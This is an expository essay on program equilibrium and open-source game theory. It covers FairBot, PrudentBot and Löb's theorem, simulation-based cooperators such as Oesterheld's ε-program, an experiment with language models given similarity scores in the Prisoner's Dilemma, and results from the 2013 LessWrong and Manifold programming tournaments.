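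Such a measure can also support the unequal bargains that Nesov worried about. However, a further theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for one and no worse for the other. Roughly, this is because a player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. The theorem requires the game to be symmetric, and each player's move must add a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other does, as it does here. The measure must treat both players alike, and no policy may count as more similar to a given policy than an exact copy of it. A player must also be able to look as different as possible from the other while playing any strategy it likes.

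The researchers then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma that allows partial cooperation, with payoffs of −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for full mutual defection. Two networks took turns adjusting to maximize their own payoff against the other. In 26 runs from random starting networks, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.257.

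In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate with similar policies and defect against different ones. When the networks were trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average.

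These results show that networks can find cooperative equilibria with some help, but the cooperation is fragile. The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training, but soon unlearned part of this cooperation when they began adapting to each other. Practice against copies and random opponents also does not prepare a network for a capable opponent that has learned to look similar while defecting.

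### Language models and similarity scores

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine language models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, giving them a similarity score between 0% and 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of its games, and less often at higher scores.

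Claude Haiku 4.5's earlier calculation gave 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. These figures fit a game with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 3 for exploiting a cooperator, where the co-player makes the opposite choice whenever it does not match. In such a game, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the score is above 0.75 if the score is the probability of a match, or above 0.5 if it is the probability of a link. Most of the models switched at roughly these levels.

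The researchers also propose a definition of equilibrium for similar players. Each player assumes that if it changes its strategy, the other makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keeps its own. If *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If *b* is 1, the players must choose whichever shared strategy is best for them both. Suppose each player gets 5 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who abandons mutual cooperation then expects 6 − 5*b*, and one who abandons mutual defection expects 5*b*. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable when *b* is at least 0.2, and mutual defection when *b* is at most 0.2.

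The models did not always use the scores well. Some cooperated less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Three cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise. In the game that Oesterheld and colleagues studied, submitting a less cooperative policy changes the number that the opponent sees, which discourages defection. A random score stays the same whatever the other player does, so a defector could exploit a model that relied on it without being penalized.

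## Programs that cooperate by proving what the other will do

In 2009, Yudkowsky described a kind of opponent that his timeless decision theory could not handle in general. The theory works when an agent can treat the other player's move as a function of the agent's own. In Newcomb's problem, this function is part of the problem's description, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, it follows from symmetry.

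A more demanding opponent might cooperate only with an agent that would match its move, whether that move was to cooperate or defect. It would defect against an agent that cooperates unconditionally. The opponent's move therefore depends on how the agent's move depends on the opponent's. If the agent follows the same rule, each player's condition refers to the other's, creating an infinite regress. Yudkowsky could stop this regress only when both players could expect to reason symmetrically.

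Programs that read each other's code can easily be opponents of this kind, because the code determines what a program would do in other situations as well as this one. Yet some programs with quite different code still cooperate. They avoid the regress by using a condition that refers to something definite, such as a text or a proof.

### Matching texts

The simplest such condition is that the two programs' texts match. R. Preston McAfee published the clique program, which uses this condition, in 1984. J. V. Howard published it in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz presented it later. Tennenholtz's 2004 paper introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the players choose programs instead of moves.

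If both players submit the clique program, the texts match and each player gets 5. If one player submits anything else, the other's clique program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1, which is at least 4 less. Nobody can exploit the clique program, since it cooperates only with an exact copy, which cooperates too.

Access to source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, and so are many unequal arrangements. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gave Filan an example in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two programs could check each other's texts and, if these match what they expect, one always cooperates while the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, they would average 3 and 5.4 respectively. The player getting 3 has a poor deal, but submitting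 any other program would trigger defection and leave that player with at most 1.

One added comment is enough to break the cooperation between clique programs. Suppose one player submits the usual line of code and the other submits this:

```python
# version 2
return "C" if their_source == my_source else "D"
```

The first program compares its one line with the second program's two lines and defects. The second also finds a difference and defects, so each player gets 1 even though the machine carries out the same instruction for both. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, also uses a comment as his example of an irrelevant change that leads to defection. Rewording one program's instruction as "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" would also make both defect. The versions written by the program's inventors would have defected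 against each other, because Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of mathematical logic.

Deleting comments before the comparison, as Alice and Bob do, would fix only the first of these failures. A programmer could also give the program a list of acceptable texts. But LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, point out that the programmers would then have to anticipate one another's programs and make sure that everything on the list would cooperate in return.

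### FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects:

```python
def fairbot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent cooperates with FairBot"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The function `provable` looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms let us reason about programs because numbers can encode a program's text and every step of its run. A computer can check a proof, since each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. It can therefore search for proofs by checking every possible text in order of length.

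FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because there is a short proof that it does. DefectBot always defects, so as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about programs, there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot defects. Under the same assumption, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates.

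The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each appears to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate, and neither is programmed to go first. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, since each program could have found a correct proof, but so does mutual defection, since there could have been no proof to find. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them initially either predicted mutual defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

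### Löb's theorem

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. For any statement P, if Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the claim seems harmless, and one might expect arithmetic to prove it for every P. For example, if P is 0 = 1, which is false, proving the claim would amount to proving that arithmetic contains no contradiction. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic could then prove 0 = 1. This gives Gödel's result that consistent arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

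The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P". A sentence can refer to itself in this way for much the same reason that a program can reconstruct its own text. Arithmetic can then reason as follows, assuming that it has already proved "if P is provable, then P is true":

1. Suppose S is provable. Then it is also provable that S is provable, because one can check the proof. Combining this with S gives a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
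2. If P is provable, then P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
3. The last sentence of step 2 is S itself, so arithmetic has now proved S.
4. Arithmetic can check this proof and conclude that S is provable. By step 2, P is true.

### Two FairBots with different texts

Suppose FairBot 1 is written in Python, with a comment at the top, and FairBot 2 is written in another language without comments. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". LaVictoire and colleagues give the following proof that both statements are true:

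| Step | What Peano arithmetic can prove | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If A is provable, then B is true. If B is provable, then A is true. | Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. |
| 2 | If A and B are each provable, then both are true. | This combines the two parts of step 1. |
| 3 | If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable. | A proof of both statements contains all that is needed to prove either one. |
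| 4 | If "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. | This follows from steps 3 and 2. |
| 5 | A and B are both true. | Löb's theorem applies to step 4, with "A and B" as P. |

Since A and B are provable in arithmetic, each FairBot's search succeeds, so both cooperate and get 5. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished 2012 draft. The idea grew out of an attempt to make programs cooperate when they had the same algorithm but different source code.

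The texts of the two programs matter only in step 1, which requires each program to cooperate whenever there is a proof that the other does. Comments, variable names and the choice of programming language cannot affect whether a program meets that requirement. FairBot 1 doesn't have to detect that FairBot 2 is a FairBot, summarise how their texts differ or prove that their moves match.

The two programs don't need to use the same axioms. LaVictoire and colleagues show that a FairBot can cooperate with another whose axioms contradict its own. One of their examples uses Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. A FairBot with this axiom would no longer be safe from exploitation, because it could "prove" that an opponent cooperates when that opponent in fact cooperates only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

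A comment still matters if it changes what the opponent does. Suppose an opponent cooperates only with programs whose text begins with `# Alice`. A FairBot with that comment can prove that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates too. A FairBot that begins with `# Bob` finds no proof and defects, which is also the correct response to the opponent's behaviour.

The proof does not depend on cooperation being the better outcome, and Oesterheld notes that it would work if the moves had arbitrary labels. Two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove that the other defects will both defect, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The proof is the same as FairBot's, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged throughout. Filan compares choosing between these designs to choosing which self-fulfilling prophecy to set up.

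### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 5 from CooperateBot, although it could get 6 by defecting. The same researchers designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. Like the demanding opponent that Yudkowsky described, PrudentBot refuses to cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

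The second test needs stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof in Peano arithmetic that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot must therefore prove that no such proof exists. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including the false one that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot would thus have to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot do, so its second search adds this consistency as an axiom. With only the original axioms, two PrudentBots would fail each other's second test and both would defect.

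With the extra axiom, FairBot and PrudentBot both pass the second test. When they meet, only the first test remains. It has the same form as step 1 of the proof for two FairBots, so the rest of that proof applies. The rest of the proof also applies to two PrudentBots.

Each cell below gives the row program's move, the column program's move and the row program's payoff:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Clique program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
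|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C: 5 | C, D: 0 | C, D: 0 | C, C: 5 | C, D: 0 |
| **DefectBot** | D, C: 6 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 |
| **Clique program** | D, C: 6 | D, D: 1 | C, C: 5 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 |
| **FairBot** | C, C: 5 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 | C, C: 5 | C, C: 5 |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C: 6 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 | C, C: 5 | C, C: 5 |

Neither FairBot nor PrudentBot ever cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can score more than 5 points against either. Two FairBots, two PrudentBots, or one of each therefore form a program equilibrium. A player facing FairBot loses nothing by switching to CooperateBot, but a player facing PrudentBot would lose all 5 points by doing so.

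PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all five programs in the table, but not against every opponent. For example, against a program that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with CooperateBot, FairBot would get 5 and PrudentBot only 1. An opponent can cooperate or defect based on any feature of a program's code, so no program does best against every opponent.

LaVictoire and colleagues use the example of a cold to answer readers who may see FairBot's generosity towards CooperateBot as a virtue. A cold virus could mutate and make its host seriously ill, but it almost never does. In that sense it "cooperates", yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. This is a fair reply for the game as defined, because the payoffs already include any sympathy the players feel. It doesn't show that people should exploit a trusting person, whose interests they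 may well care about.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above could not run on a real computer. If its opponent defects, there is no proof to find, so the search never ends and FairBot never returns "D". The 2014 analysis avoids this by letting the programs consult an imaginary oracle that reveals whether a proof exists. The bounded analogues remained unproved as of 2021, according to a note on the preprint page of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. LaVictoire and colleagues had been too optimistic when they wrote that their methods had bounded versions and that all their theorems would hold for them with the right parameters.

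Critch had already dealt with the central case, in which FairBot plays against its copy. His FairBot searches only for proofs of at most *k* characters and defects if it finds none, so it always finishes. He proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem for statements P(*k*) that depend on a number *k*. Roughly, if arithmetic can prove, for all *k* at once, that P(*k*) is true whenever it has a proof of at most *k* characters, then arithmetic can also prove P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. Let P(*k*) be the statement that FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy. If P(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P(*k*) is true. The theorem therefore applies, and the two copies cooperate if *k* is large enough.

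The limit can exceed the length of the required proof because a single general argument covers every *k*. Applying that argument to a particular limit only requires writing in the number, and even 10¹⁰⁰ takes just 333 binary digits. The limit grows much faster than its number of digits, so the whole proof fits once the limit is large enough.

Critch also showed that the two programs can cooperate even if their texts and limits differ, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other cooperates. Both limits must also be above a threshold, and each program must allow extra characters for an opponent with a longer text.

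Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem. Knowing it would matter in practice, because searching every possible proof takes an enormous amount of computation. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts that are 100 characters long. A usable program would need a much better way to find proofs, or an opponent that supplied one.

Oesterheld doubts that programs could prove much about one another in practice. Filan treats proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem also holds for such beliefs. If so, the theory would apply much more widely. But the argument for two FairBots depends on exact logical steps, which do not automatically work for beliefs held with 95% confidence.

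### What researchers had settled by 2026

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the bounded theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The results include a bounded Löb's theorem for a specific version of Peano arithmetic and a proof that two bounded FairBots cooperate if their limit is large enough.

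Much of the work went into a step that Critch had assumed. Löb's argument requires arithmetic to check its own proofs, and the bounded version needs these checks to be short. Critch expected the length of a check to grow in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

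Their proof doesn't give the threshold, but the bound allows it to be enormous. For example, if the proof to be checked had a length of log₂ *k*, the sixteenth power of that length would stay below *k* only once *k* exceeded about 3 × 10³². The real threshold could be far smaller, because this calculation uses an upper limit on how much work checking takes.

Duclaux and colleagues also showed that FairBot defects against the program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. In their system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof produces another proof of the same length. The swap turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 6 and the seemingly more trusting program gets 0.

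The bounded version of PrudentBot defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, as it should. Whether it cooperates with FairBot or with itself is still unknown. The difficulty is proving that a search will fail. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most *k* characters that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and make the proof wrong. It therefore finds none and defects, but no proof of at most *k* characters shows that it does.

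FairBot defects against DefectBot only after its own proof search has failed, so PrudentBot's second test requires a proof of that failure. If this proof fits within *k* characters, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate and get 5 each. Otherwise they both defect and get 1 each. Showing that it fits would also show that arithmetic can prove, in about *n* symbols, that no proof of up to about *n* symbols leads to a contradiction. Logicians do not know whether this is possible. The bounded PrudentBot uses the same axioms and the same limit for both tests, whereas the 2014 design used stronger axioms for the second. Allowing longer proofs in the second test might therefore help.

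For now, the bounded FairBot is better supported. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of programs in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. In some, only FairBot survived, but in most it shared the population with CooperateBot and another cooperative program. CooperateBot can survive because FairBot cooperates with it, so it does just as well as FairBot once the defectors have gone. The open question about proof lengths affects two of the pairings. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to it, 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation.

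### How this differs from timeless decision theory

FairBot needs to read its opponent's code, but the opponent does not have to resemble it. A TDT agent can cooperate with a copy whose code it has never seen if a reliable organiser confirms that the two match. FairBot would defect there, because it would have no code to prove anything about. However, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which runs no proof search and shares none of FairBot's reasoning. A TDT agent would defect against CooperateBot, because changing the agent's own output would not change CooperateBot's move.

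FairBot also never compares payoffs, so it would follow the same rule in a game where mutual defection was better for everyone. Its programmer decided in advance that it should cooperate if it can prove that its opponent will. TDT is meant to give an agent a reason to act on such a proof. When a commenter objected that anyone allowed to reason from symmetry could solve the Prisoner's Dilemma without TDT, Yudkowsky replied that an agent needs permission to act on a proof that two outputs match. In his view, TDT permits this and causal decision theory does not.

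The two approaches also use the word "if" differently. In TDT, "if I defected" means changing the output of the agent's computation and working out what else would change. In arithmetic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The arithmetic meaning is sometimes harmless. Oesterheld describes a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When it plays an exact copy, both halves of the statement are equivalent, so the proof is easy and does not need Löb's theorem. Moving a few spaces in one program's source code makes the proof only slightly harder.

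In other programs, the difference causes problems. Suppose a programmer tries to write Yudkowsky's demanding opponent directly, as a program that cooperates if it can prove "I cooperate exactly when my opponent does". Against CooperateBot, this statement reduces to "I cooperate". The program therefore cooperates if it can prove that it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, it does cooperate, even though it was supposed to defect against CooperateBot.

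Duclaux and colleagues found a similar problem in a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". With a large enough proof limit, this program defects against every opponent, although Critch and two co-authors had written in 2022 that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. If the program defects, "I cooperate" is false, so the whole "if" statement is true. A proof that the program defects would therefore give it the proof it needs to defect, and by Löb's theorem it follows that the program does defect. PrudentBot avoids this problem by examining what its opponent does against DefectBot, an actual match with a definite result, instead of what would follow from a move that PrudentBot may not make.

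As with the clique program, a causal decision theorist choosing which program to submit can have reason to choose FairBot. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same moment. A program that printed "D" here would have different code, and its opponent would then have found no proof that it cooperates. A causal decision theorist might overlook this and think that one of the programs should print "D" and collect 6, because neither printed move affects the other.

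## Programs that cooperate by simulation, and what tournaments showed

FairBot needs a proof about its opponent, and such a proof may be impossible to find if the opponent is, for example, a large neural network. It is often easier to run the opponent and see what it does. The simplest program of this kind runs its opponent against itself and copies the result:

```python
def mimic(opponent):
    return run(opponent, my_own_text())
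```

The function `run` executes its first argument as a program and gives it the second as input. This works well against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but two mimics playing each other never finish. The first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so no run ever returns a move to copy.

### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. A LessWrong user had suggested nearly the same program in 2013, under the name MimicBot.

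Suppose Alice and Bob are both programs of this kind, but different people wrote them:

```python
# Alice
def play(opponent):
    if random() < 0.1:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent, my_own_text())
```

```python
# Bob
def play(rival):
    if random() >= 0.2:
        move = run(rival, my_own_text())
    else:
        move = "C"
    return move
```

Each call to `random` gives a new number between 0 and 1. Alice's ε is 0.1 and Bob's is 0.2, so the programs would still differ if someone deleted the comments and renamed the variables. Alice might choose her move as follows:

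| Level | Program | Random number | What it does | Move it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real game | Alice | 0.62 | Simulates Bob | C, copied from level 1 |
| 1 | Bob | 0.45 | Simulates Alice | C, copied from level 2 |
| 2 | Alice | 0.31 | Simulates Bob | C, copied from level 3 |
| 3 | Bob | 0.08 | Cooperates outright | C |

Bob chooses his real move in a separate run with its own random numbers.

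Alice starts another simulation 90% of the time and Bob 80% of the time, so the chance that two consecutive levels both start another is 72%. Running Alice takes just under six simulations on average, and about one run in 700 takes 40 or more. The probability that the simulations go on forever is zero. They end only when one of the programs cooperates without running a simulation, and every level above then copies that move. Both programs therefore always cooperate, even though they use random numbers.

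To see whether anyone could gain by submitting something else, suppose that a program cooperates with probability *p* when it plays against Oesterheld's. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The other program gets 5 whenever Oesterheld's cooperates and an extra 1 whenever it defects itself, so its average payoff is:

5(ε + (1 − ε)*p*) + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 5ε + (4 − 5ε)*p*

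If ε is below 0.8, this is highest when *p* is 1, which gives a payoff of 5. If ε is exactly 0.8, every value of *p* gives 5, and if ε is higher, always defecting gives more than 5. Two of these programs therefore form a program equilibrium as long as neither has an ε above 0.8. Against one with an ε of 0.1, a program that always defects would get only 1.5.

This is the same condition as for near-copies, where cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the other player's probability of cooperating by at least one fifth. Here, switching from always defecting to always cooperating raises that probability from ε to 1.

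### What the program gains and loses

As with FairBot, a comment matters to Oesterheld's program only if it changes what the opponent does. The program also cooperates with some programs that search for proofs. In Filan's February 2026 interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The proof is easy to find because Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent. Both programs therefore cooperate.

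Unlike FairBot, Oesterheld's program sometimes cooperates with a defector, so it averages 1 − ε against DefectBot instead of 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the program slower, a drawback that the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also mentions. If both programs use an ε of 0.001, each needs 999 simulations on average. Filan thought it wasteful to go back and forth so many times without learning anything. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler, the software that prepares a program to run, could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work.

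Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and copying a simulated move corresponds to later rounds. Other strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move can become programs in the same way, and each program is as easy to exploit as the strategy it came from.

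Like FairBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn it an extra point. Filan found this disappointing. Oesterheld answered that a strategic opponent might submit CooperateBot half the time, and otherwise submit a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program facing CooperateBot could then be in the real game or in a simulation run by the second program. Defecting gains 1 point if the game is real but loses 5 if it is a simulation.

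This is a good reason to be cautious when the opponent is an expert. Oesterheld agreed that it is much weaker in a tournament, where he would expect perhaps 30% of the programs not to work. It is also no reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it.

### More players and more outcomes

With three players, the natural approach is for a program to simulate both of the others. Each simulation then starts two more, and they multiply faster than they stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that if ε is 0.1, at most one run in nine ever finishes.

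Their solution is to generate a list of random numbers first and pass it to every simulation. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.07. The third number is the first below ε, so the program looks back at two imaginary earlier rounds. It simulates all the players with the list starting at 0.07, and they move immediately. It then simulates them with the list starting at 0.31, and they look back at one round before moving. The simulations all stop at the same number, and the program can respond to everything that happened in both imaginary rounds.

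Every run now finishes, but if ε is small, a few runs take so long that the average running time is infinite. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so the average becomes finite if the program stores and reuses each result.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if all the players receive the same random list, simulation-based programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets more than it could secure while the others punish it. This is essentially the same range that programs can sustain by comparing texts. If each player has only its own random numbers, the range can be smaller.

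Their example is a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. The first pirate can grab 14 unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose she uses her private random numbers to grab 75% of the time. The others simulate her with different random numbers, so each detects a grab at most 75% of the time, independently of the other. They therefore both hire lawyers only about 56% of the time, and she averages 10.75. If they punish her by grabbing gold themselves, she still averages about 10.66.

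Without a shared random list, universal cooperation among the pirates is therefore not an equilibrium for these programs. Cooper and colleagues show the same for a much wider class of programs that use one another's code only by running it. Programs that instead compare the text of their code can sustain universal cooperation.

The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is easier, because each player's payoff is just a sum: 5 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if the player defects. For games like this, Cooper and colleagues prove that private random numbers are enough to sustain any payoffs above 1 that the players could produce by choosing independently. These include 5 each and unequal splits such as 3 and 5.4. Simulation therefore makes cooperation less fragile but doesn't settle how the players should divide the gains. Oesterheld told Filan that he had very mixed feelings about results of this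 kind, because they also allow a great many bad outcomes.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen organised a tournament on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss TDT. Each entrant submitted one program in the language Scheme. The program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return a move. It played one round against every other entry. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector. The prize was half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

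Clique programs had little chance under these rules because entrants could not copy one another's code. Before the deadline, some participants discussed cooperating with any program that began with the same 117 characters. Another entrant announced that his program would look for an instruction to cooperate near the start of its opponent's code. Someone then suggested a program that appeared to begin with "if 1 equals 1, cooperate" but had redefined "equals" so that the test always failed.

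There were 21 entries. According to Mennen (2013), in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. A commenter later ran the whole tournament another 100 times, which changed the order:

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
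| rpglover64 | Chose either move with equal probability | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose either move with equal probability | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Simulated its opponent, but always defected in practice | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponent and looked for altered copies | 34 | 34.37 |
| Quinn | Waited nine seconds and defected, except against CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
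| Three entrants | Always cooperated | 24, 28 and 26 | 26.12, 26.06 and 26.10 |

The three programs that always cooperated behaved identically, but their original scores ranged from 24 to 28, so a difference of a few points means very little in those results. The repeats reduce the effect of luck, but they use the same 21 programs, and a different group of entrants could have produced a different winner.

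Many entries recognised a cooperative opponent by running its code. This is unreliable against an opponent that moves at random, because the opponent may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. At least four of the 21 entries moved at random. Oesterheld's program would have the same difficulty, but opponents would not gain by defecting at random. With payoffs of 5, 1, 6 and 0 and an ε of 0.1, a program like Sy's would average 2.2 against Oesterheld's, while a cooperator would get 5.

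### Why the entries failed to cooperate

selbram's program shows how much depended on the other entries. It was a mimic with an extra check, which was meant to make it defect against programs that did not properly simulate their opponents. selbram had expected many more mimics and much more mutual cooperation. As it turned out, the program defected against everyone.

Other entries searched their opponent's code for particular words. One cooperated with selbram's program because it found the word "quine" in the code, but selbram's program defected. The same entry would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot, because it treated the absence of "quine", "eval" and "thread" as a good sign. Another entrant noticed before the deadline that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but submitted it anyway.

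Some programs failed for technical reasons. nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used `eval`, Scheme's command for running code, as many of the simulating programs did. HonoreDB's ran out of time against Quinn's. Four of the longest programs used timers to abandon simulations that took too long. The participants described these failures individually but did not count how many games each kind of problem decided.

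Quinn made the program wait nine seconds so that an opponent that simulated it twice would exceed the ten-second limit and get 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. Quinn expected to get only 1 point from such opponents anyway and thought the program might as well lower their scores. Lowering an opponent's score makes sense for someone who wants to finish first, but players in the Prisoner's Dilemma care only about their own points.

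The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* says the most principled approach is to pay entrants in proportion to their points, but notes that tournaments usually reward rank. The two methods can give very different results even if no player tries to lower another's score. Suppose A and B cooperate with each other in a four-player tournament, and every other pair defects. A gets 7 points and ties for first. If every pair except A and D cooperates instead, A gets 11 points but ties for last.

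The tournament is therefore poor evidence against Oesterheld's result, which is only that a player facing his program cannot gain by submitting a different one. The result does not predict what strangers will submit. But the tournament casts doubt on one of the result's assumptions, that a program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. BloodyShrimp's program, for example, recorded the length of its opponent's code and defected if the length changed, since this suggested that the opponent had passed on an altered copy of itself. A program that can recognise a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

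### Short programs on Manifold

Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, later hosted similar tournaments with much shorter programs. One allowed 240 characters of JavaScript. *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes another for repeated games. It allowed 300 characters and gave each program the source code of both players and the history of moves.

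Filan entered a Manifold tournament in which each person could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. He realised afterwards that the best plan would have been to submit two programs that cooperated only with his third, and bet on the third. Those two programs would have sacrificed their own points, so their scores would have been little evidence of how to play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

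Many programs in that tournament cooperated if the opponent's code contained an agreed string meaning "I will cooperate with you", and otherwise defected. The string doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a programmer can put it in a comment and still write a program that defects. Programs that ran for too long were disqualified, and few entrants managed a more sophisticated analysis within the time limit. Filan thought that a simple check of the text was still better than nothing.
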